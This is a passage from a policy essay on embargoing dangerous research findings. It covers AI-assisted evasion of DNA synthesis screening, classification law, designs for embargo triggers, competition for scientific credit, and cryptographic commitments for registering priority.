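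This embargo had a better chance of ending than the botulinum one because the people building the defence had the information they needed. The team also had a sensible rule for deciding whom to tell. Jake Beal, who worked on the repairs at the research company RTX BBN, reasoned that keeping the secret from someone who could reproduce the experiment in a few hours gained little. The same reasoning supports a short embargo, since the AI tools were public and an attacker with similar skills might have had the same idea.

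The trigger was still rather vague. "Widely adopted" could mean half of all companies or nearly all of them, and the collaborators apparently judged for themselves when adoption was wide enough. A repaired filter also does nothing at a company that doesn't screen its orders. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, the *Science* paper, reports that the repairs greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work, but they didn't catch everything. Horvitz expected screening software to need regular updates, like an operating system, so an embargo that waited for a perfect filter would never have ended.

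The team withheld its most sensitive data and code even after the repairs. It sorted them into tiers by how much harm they could do and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Scientists who want access have to explain who they are and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement before they receive anything. The US government had failed to set up a similar system for the bird flu papers.

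The arrangement also answers some of the questions that Casadevall and colleagues asked in 2013. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. IBBIS can release the data when the risks subside, but Microsoft's description gives no date for deciding whether they have and no way to measure them. A measure would be useful because people who guard dangerous data have little to gain by releasing it.

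Sharing data in tiers also makes a leak more likely over time. If IBBIS approved 50 scientists and each had a 0.1% chance per month of leaking the data, there would be a 45% chance of a leak within a year. That risk may be acceptable for data that would help many researchers and only slightly help an attacker. For the most dangerous tier, IBBIS might do better to run an analysis for a scientist and return only the result.

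### What happens if nobody acts

Under American secrecy law, ordinary classified information eventually becomes public unless an official acts to keep it secret, whereas nuclear weapons data stays secret unless an official acts to release it.

For ordinary information, President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) requires officials who classify it to set a date or event for its release, based on how long it is likely to stay sensitive. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Duration of classification* requires them to look first for a date or event within ten years. If they can't find one, they normally choose ten years, or up to 25 if ten is too short. They can extend the period later only if the information still meets the standard for secrecy.

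Agencies can ask a panel to let them keep some information secret for longer than 25 years. They must apply at least a year ahead, explain why, and give either a new date or a "specific and independently verifiable event" for declassification. The panel can refuse. The order also prevents agencies from prolonging secrecy by doing nothing. For example, when the national declassification centre refers old records to another agency with an interest in them, that agency has a year to respond. If it misses the deadline, it can no longer influence whether they are declassified.

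The order makes exceptions for the most lasting dangers. Information that would reveal a human source's identity or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can be classified from the start for up to 75 years.

Separate rules cover what the law calls Restricted Data, which includes the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of their explosive material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) prohibits automatic release of this data. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires continuous review instead of an expiry date. The Energy Department reviews its guides to what is secret at least every five years, and members of the public can propose information for release.

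These different defaults make sense if the risks change differently over time. A plan for a military exercise matters little once the exercise is over. A bomb design from 1960 would still be useful to a state that wanted a bomb today, better machine tools could make it easier to use, and there is no equivalent of a software patch to protect against the weapon. But the nuclear default can keep harmless information secret for decades, because an official who releases too much may cause a disaster, while one who releases too little will probably never hear about it.

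Two other provisions would be useful to AI laboratories. Officials may not use either kind of secrecy to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Such a rule would have stopped Google DeepMind from blocking papers for making Gemini look bad, but it would also forbid most embargoes on training insights, because they restrain competition. The executive order also gives a document that draws on several secrets the longest of their durations, and it encourages officials to put a small secret portion in a separate addendum so that people can read the rest. A laboratory whose paper contains both a training insight and a dangerous application could likewise put the application in an addendum.

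A leak does not automatically end either kind of secrecy, partly because official confirmation can add to the damage by telling readers that a leaked document is genuine. The nuclear rules bar people with access from commenting on whether published information is secret or accurate, but require a senior official to consider releasing it if the leak is credible enough. Refusing to comment works better for a weapon design than for a software flaw, because if attackers already have the details of a flaw, silence mostly harms people who could have protected themselves.

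Officials can also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something more. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn of the same danger in research, which they call the "composition problem". In staged disclosure, a laboratory may release four parts of a dangerous method, each harmless alone, before realising that readers can work out the fifth. Before each stage, someone should therefore check what readers could work out by combining the next part with everything already public.

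### Matching the rule to the risk

An embargo should expire by default only if withholding the finding for too long would be worse than publishing it by mistake. If a laboratory forgets about a training recipe, publishing it by accident after a year or two will do little harm, but accidentally publishing a toxin method could be a disaster.

| Time profile | Rule | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, such as a training recipe | A date a few months away, or earlier if a rival publishes | Publish |
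| Flat, such as a toxin method few people are looking for | A yearly review at which the holder has to justify withholding afresh | Withhold, and tell an outside body about the missed review |
| Rising, such as the same method as equipment gets cheaper | Withhold until a named defence works, with regular reviews | Withhold, and tell an outside body about the missed review |
| Ends when a defence arrives, such as a software flaw | Publish once enough people have the defence, or on a latest date | Publish |
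| Unclear, such as a new model's capacity for misuse | Stages, with a test before each one | Stay at the current stage |

The rule for a rising risk makes sense only if the secret is likely to keep and someone is building the defence.

A condition-triggered embargo needs more precise wording than "until it is safe". Suppose a laboratory has found a new way to get dangerous proteins past DNA screening. A usable trigger might read:

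> The laboratory will publish the method when companies that fill 90% of commercial DNA orders detect at least 95 of 100 test designs. An independent testing body, which already has the method, will run the test every three months and publish the result. If the companies have not passed by 1 December 2027, a panel with no stake in the work will decide whether the laboratory may keep withholding the method, and for how long. If the method leaks, the panel will meet within two days, and the testing body will immediately send the details to every DNA company it can verify.

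The numbers in this example are invented, and choosing real ones would be difficult. A pass mark of 95 might be too low if the five missed designs were the most poisonous, and waiting for 100 could prolong the embargo indefinitely. The companies could also adjust their filters to catch the test designs and little else, so the testing body would have to keep its designs secret and replace them regularly.

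The judge needs the material as well as the authority to decide. A neutral panel without the botulinum bacterium could only have repeated the California team's claim that no antitoxin worked. The wording should also name an office or organisation instead of a person, because people change jobs. The executive order, for example, lets an official's successor release what the official classified.

The review date matters most if the test turns out to be impossible or the companies lose interest. At the review, the panel should ask what has changed since the embargo began, who is still working on the defence and how much longer they need. If it heard the same answers a year earlier, it should doubt that another year will help.

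The plan for leaks has to treat a rumour differently from a working method. If a journalist reports only that someone has found a gap in DNA screening, publishing the method would give attackers much more than the report did. If a stranger has posted the whole method, the laboratory can publish its own account so that defenders have a reliable version. In either case, the DNA companies need the details at once.

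Publishing the trigger can reveal sensitive information, since a reader of this one would learn that a way past the filters exists. The executive order lets officials leave the reason for secrecy and the release instructions off a document if including them would reveal another secret. A laboratory with the same problem could give the trigger's wording to the testing body in confidence and announce only that it is withholding a finding, who will judge when to release it, and when the next review is due.

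## How competition for credit shortens embargoes

A laboratory that fears coming second may publish early, however carefully the embargo's trigger is worded. An embargo mostly benefits strangers, who may never learn that they were in danger, but the team that kept quiet loses the credit if another team publishes first. Scientists care about credit because they usually can't sell a discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1957 that a scientist's only remaining property right in a result is other people's recognition of who produced it.

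### Two teams with the same secret

Suppose two teams have independently found the same way to evade DNA screening, and repairing the filters will take six months. The discovery is worth 10 units of credit, split evenly if both teams publish on the same day. Otherwise, the first to publish gets 9 and the other gets 1. Both teams also care about safety, so each feels the equivalent of a 3-unit loss if either team publishes before the repair is finished.

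| | Team B waits | Team B publishes now |
|---|---|---|
| Team A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| Team A publishes now | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A does better by publishing (6 instead of 5). If B publishes, A still does better by publishing (2 instead of −2). B faces the same choice, so both publish and get 2 each, although each would have got 5 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The harm to everyone else might be 300 units, but both teams would still publish, because each counts only 3 of those units in its own payoff.

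A team that knows of no rival still has to consider that one may appear. If it publishes now, it gets 9 − 3 = 6. If it waits six months, it gets 9 if nobody overtakes it and −2 if somebody does. At a rediscovery rate of 1% a month, waiting yields about 8.4 on average, so the team waits. The average falls to about 4 at 10% a month and to slightly below zero at 30%. The team stops being willing to wait when the rate reaches about 5% a month.

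The pressure to publish is therefore strongest where rediscovery is fastest. When the chance of rediscovery is 30% a month, publishing early does little extra damage, since the finding would probably have come out before the repair anyway. Early publication does the most damage at intermediate rates. At 10% a month, the finding would have had a 55% chance of staying secret until the filters were ready, but the team still publishes early.

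### What it costs to come second

Merton collected evidence that rediscovery is common. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) describes 264 discoveries that two or more people made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton thought many apparently unique discoveries would also have had a second discoverer if other people hadn't stopped work when they saw the answer in print. We can't calculate a rediscovery rate from his list because he looked only for discoveries made more than once.

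Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much a team loses by finishing second in such a race. They used the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins. A deposit stays hidden until publication, usually for two to six months, so Hill and Stein could find teams that had finished the same structure without knowing about each other. They found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017.

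The losing papers got 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. But the loser still got 44% of the pair's citations, so the race was far from winner-take-all. The effect on careers was also moderate on average. Scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, with a loss of 34% for newcomers and 16% for veterans.

In the two-team game with a 56–44 split, publishing first gives A only 5.6 − 3 = 2.6, so A should wait if it expects B to wait, but still publish if it expects B to publish. The teams no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, and they can both wait if they trust each other.

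Scientists expect a less even split, however. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. They also expected being scooped to reduce their citations by 59%, when the actual penalty was 21%. Together, their estimates imply an average loss of about 16% of citations, roughly 25 times the real figure of 0.6%. Telling researchers these numbers might be an easy way to make them more patient.

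But 3% is too low for a long embargo. If that is the risk over four months, the risk over two years is about 17%. The 21% penalty may also be too low for AI and mathematics. The losing teams in the main study had already finished their work, and Hill and Stein suspect that a second paper may be worth more in an experimental field, where it confirms the first, than in pure mathematics. If two teams publish proofs of a famous conjecture, the split of credit may well be closer to 9–1.

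Fear of being beaten to a result also makes researchers hurry. Teams in the most competitive protein races deposited their structures two months sooner than teams working on less sought-after proteins, and their work was significantly worse, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). Teams in such a hurry seem unlikely to set aside two months for a safety review.

### The uranium papers

Physicists tried to organise a voluntary embargo in 1939, just after the discovery that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, realised that if each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might be possible. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting they keep such results quiet. In March, Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's groups both found the extra neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to establish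 priority, but asked the journal to delay publishing them.

Joliot-Curie's team had the same result and published it in *Nature* on 18 March. The team declined to join the embargo, and in April it published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The Americans then released their own papers. Within days of the second French paper, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German authorities about uranium's possibilities. They might have done so anyway, since fission had been discovered in Germany and the discovery was already public.

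A second attempt, in 1940, worked much better. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee that reviewed uranium papers for American journals and asked authors to hold back the sensitive ones. The journals kept each paper's arrival date. Louis Turner's paper on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium reached the *Physical Review* in May 1940, and the journal printed it in 1946 with the original date. It did the same for papers from early 1941 in which Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues reported discovering plutonium. Seaborg shared a Nobel Prize in 1951, so the five-year delay evidently didn't deprive him of credit.

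The dates of receipt removed one reason to refuse, but other things had also changed since 1939, when one unwilling team had been enough to end the embargo. France had fallen, American physicists feared a German bomb, and the committee covered nearly all the journals that mattered to them.

Outsiders could also notice secrecy on this scale. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so Stalin had other evidence too.

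### Twenty-four years without credit

British government cryptographers had a much less satisfying experience. In 1970 James Ellis, of the intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key. This is now called *public-key cryptography*, and it protects most internet traffic. Ellis couldn't find a practical method, but in 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, heard about the idea and worked one out in an evening. Their colleague Malcolm Williamson soon found another.

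GCHQ kept all of this secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, together with a method equivalent to Williamson's, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised a version of Cocks's method, now known as RSA. GCHQ acknowledged its employees' work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The five who published later won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, while the British inventors received a commemorative plaque from an engineering society and brief mentions in textbooks.

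Seaborg kept the credit because his competitors were bound by the same secrecy, and an outside journal held his dated papers. Cocks's memo stayed inside GCHQ, which wouldn't confirm that the memo existed, while outsiders were free to publish. An AI laboratory that withholds a finding on its own is more like GCHQ.

This was not obviously unfair. Diffie and Hellman published a method that others could use, while the British discovery had done very little for anyone as a secret. Hill and Stein point out that rewarding the first to publish encourages disclosure, which other scientists need. People would have less reason to publish their discoveries if they could keep them secret and still get full credit.

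### Careers at AI companies

An AI company can often profit by keeping a training insight secret, but the researcher who found it then can't put it on a CV. A scientist at Google DeepMind complained about its embargo for this reason. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups, imagined several ways the desire for credit could cause problems. In one, a talented young researcher chooses an employer that doesn't review risky work, because publishing everything is better for a career. In another, a researcher withholds a discovery for fear of misuse and loses the credit, because there was no way to register it without publishing it. The second is close to what happened to Cocks.

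The measurements from biology suggest that junior researchers have the most to lose, and they usually have little say in how long an embargo lasts. A company could make up for some of this loss by promoting people for withheld work or letting a senior scientist vouch for it to a later employer. These steps would help researchers get their next job but wouldn't produce citations.

An AI company and its researchers both want to be first to solve a famous mathematical problem. *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026) described the dispute over OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow with a $1 million prize, as a new kind of scientific arms race. *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread begun in 2024, relays a complaint from the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent a year on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They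 had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster feared that the company had trained its model on those drafts. OpenAI denied having seen the work.

The race to prove VP ≠ VNP was even closer. This conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, says roughly that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released its own later the same day, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, puts the gap at about four hours.

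If each company had picked a random moment that month, the chance of the two releases falling within four hours of each other would have been about 1%. OpenAI may have had a proof ready and rushed to publish it when it saw Anthropic's, or both companies may have heard about the other's progress. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho, 2026) described the proofs as independently developed. Aaronson thinks the techniques look similar, but Anthropic proved a stronger bound, so OpenAI published a weaker version of a result that was already out. That makes sense if OpenAI mainly wanted to show that it also had a proof.

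Nobody can use a proof of VP ≠ VNP in an attack, so this race was harmless. But two companies reached a 47-year-old goal at nearly the same time, which is a bad sign for embargoes on similar findings. If one had wanted to wait six months for safety reasons, it would have been right to worry that the other would publish first.

OpenAI published 372 mathematical results together on 6 October because an advisory group of mathematicians recommended it, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*. Competition therefore did not cause the joint release. One of the results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, has a file name dated 23 September, which suggests that the company held it for about two weeks. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help. Although the company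 had time to get advice, it evidently did not have enough to edit the paper.

### Claiming a discovery without publishing it

A journal can accept a paper, record the date and keep the text secret, as the *Physical Review* did. The Protein Data Bank routinely does the same with structures, but an early date alone doesn't secure the credit. Hill and Stein define the winner of a race as the team whose structure came out first, even if another team deposited earlier, and winners received more citations. A dated deposit is therefore useful only if editors and readers agree to honour it. Some journals now consider scooped papers within a grace period, but an embargo could easily outlast it. Any editor or reviewer who reads the deposit could also leak it.

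A team can avoid showing the paper to anyone by publishing a *cryptographic commitment*. The team runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters. Anyone with the file can recompute the string, but nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or make a different file that produces the same string. The team publishes the string now and the paper after the embargo, so readers can check that the paper hasn't changed.

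Astronomers did something similar with anagrams. In 1610 Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn as a jumble of letters, which Johannes Kepler wrongly unscrambled as a message about the moons of Mars. Modern hashes are much safer, but a short secret needs random characters added before hashing. Otherwise, if the secret is only the name of the faulty part in a program with 10,000 parts, an attacker could hash all 10,000 names and see which one matches.

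Anthropic used cryptographic commitments when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the company published hashes of some of its reports and promised to replace them with the reports after disclosure. Commitments suit software flaws because the wait is short and anyone can then test the claim.

A hash shows that someone had a particular text by a particular date, but not that the text is correct or that its owner came up with the idea. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have used one to prove what they had written before OpenAI's announcement, but it wouldn't have settled whether OpenAI had seen their work. A dishonest team could register hashes of ten contradictory answers and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Requiring teams to register under their names and eventually reveal every text they hashed would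 make this harder.

A *zero-knowledge proof* goes further by convincing others that a claim is true without revealing why. In March 2026 Google's quantum computing researchers announced a more efficient design for a quantum attack on the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin. They kept the design secret but published a zero-knowledge proof that they had one within the stated size that passed a set of tests. A few weeks later the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's checking program to produce a proof for an even better design that didn't exist. Google fixed the bugs, and its own result stood, but outsiders had learned that bugs in the software behind such a proof can make it unreliable.

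These proofs work when a computer can check the finding. A laboratory could use one to prove that it has a working attack on a program, but not that a molecule is poisonous, because someone has to test the molecule.

Anthropic and OpenAI took a simpler approach with the weaknesses in internet cryptography. Their joint statement contains no hash or zero-knowledge proof, so outsiders have to rely on witnesses. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, publicly confirmed that his company "were briefed on something" and called it a big deal, as Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

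The statement also leaves the question of credit open. Anthropic and OpenAI did not disclose the exact dates of discovery, so neither can easily claim to have been first. Both wait and both get some recognition, which is the outcome in the top-left square of the two-team game. The two companies had raced each other over VP ≠ VNP less than two weeks earlier, yet evidently even rivals like these can cooperate when the stakes are high enough and a government is watching.

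To publish jointly, the teams first have to find each other. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace shared the announcement of natural selection in 1858 only because Wallace happened to post his essay to Darwin. Two AI companies can't count on that, and a company that asks its rival whether it has found anything in a certain area hints that it has found something there itself. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported to the US government, which was in a good position to notice the overlap. An agreement between two companies also doesn't bind a third that hasn't reported to anybody.

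### Why an announcement can speed up rediscovery

All these methods except a private deposit reveal that there is something to find. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranks publications by how much they give away, from a "mere idea or concept" to a finished product. The idea alone may be enough for a capable rival. Ellis's idea had circulated at GCHQ for three years when Cocks heard of it, so knowing that a solution was possible didn't help everyone, but only one person needed to find it.

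An announcement mainly makes the search look more worthwhile. Suppose a search costs $5 million and success would be worth $20 million. A company that thinks it has a 10% chance of success expects to get back $2 million, so it doesn't try. If an announcement raises its estimate to 50%, it expects $10 million and starts work. Suppose also that two companies were already searching, each with a 2% chance of success per month. If eight more join them with the same chance, the probability that none succeeds within a year falls from 62% to 9%.

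The announcement can also reveal where to look. Prince advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Defenders need to know this to replace the right systems, but an attacker with many AI agents can use it to choose targets. *Partnership on AI* noted that it is similarly hard to find people to build a defence without revealing that the dangerous technology exists.

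Even a hint of an unpublished finding can set off public speculation. On 16 November Anthropic privately shared its separate results on lattice cryptography with several experts, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break. Before the group published its assessment, someone at Anthropic shared a link to the empty page where the statement would appear. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that people then speculated that RSA had been broken, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency began reviewing the claims.

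A rumour can start a search even when it is about the wrong finding. The lattice results had nothing to do with RSA and posed no practical threat to current standards. But *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) recounts that other rumours about withheld discoveries turned out to be partly right, although much of the early talk seems to have come from a misreading of Aaronson. He had predicted that laboratories were almost certainly withholding "bombshells", and that some of the algorithms would break cryptography already in use.

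Rumours are especially dangerous for embargoes that depend on what rivals are doing. Partnership on AI suggests that a team might end its delay when another group is close to publishing similar work. If two teams follow that rule, a false report that one is about to publish could lead the other to end its delay.

A laboratory can record its priority without announcing a finding if it publishes a hash every night. It could hash each document in its research archive, hash the list of those hashes, and post only the final string. To prove later that it had a finding on a certain date, it could show the document describing it and that night's list of hashes, and keep everything else secret. Because the laboratory would post a string every night, posting one on the day of a dangerous discovery wouldn't reveal anything. To date a finding that breaks RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the laboratory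 should also post the string somewhere whose dates don't depend on either, such as a printed newspaper.

Publishing a hash of a withheld finding protects the evidence that a laboratory had it first, but the laboratory still has to persuade other people to care. If a rival publishes during the embargo, most researchers will read and cite the rival's paper, and the laboratory may get little credit for its earlier hash.
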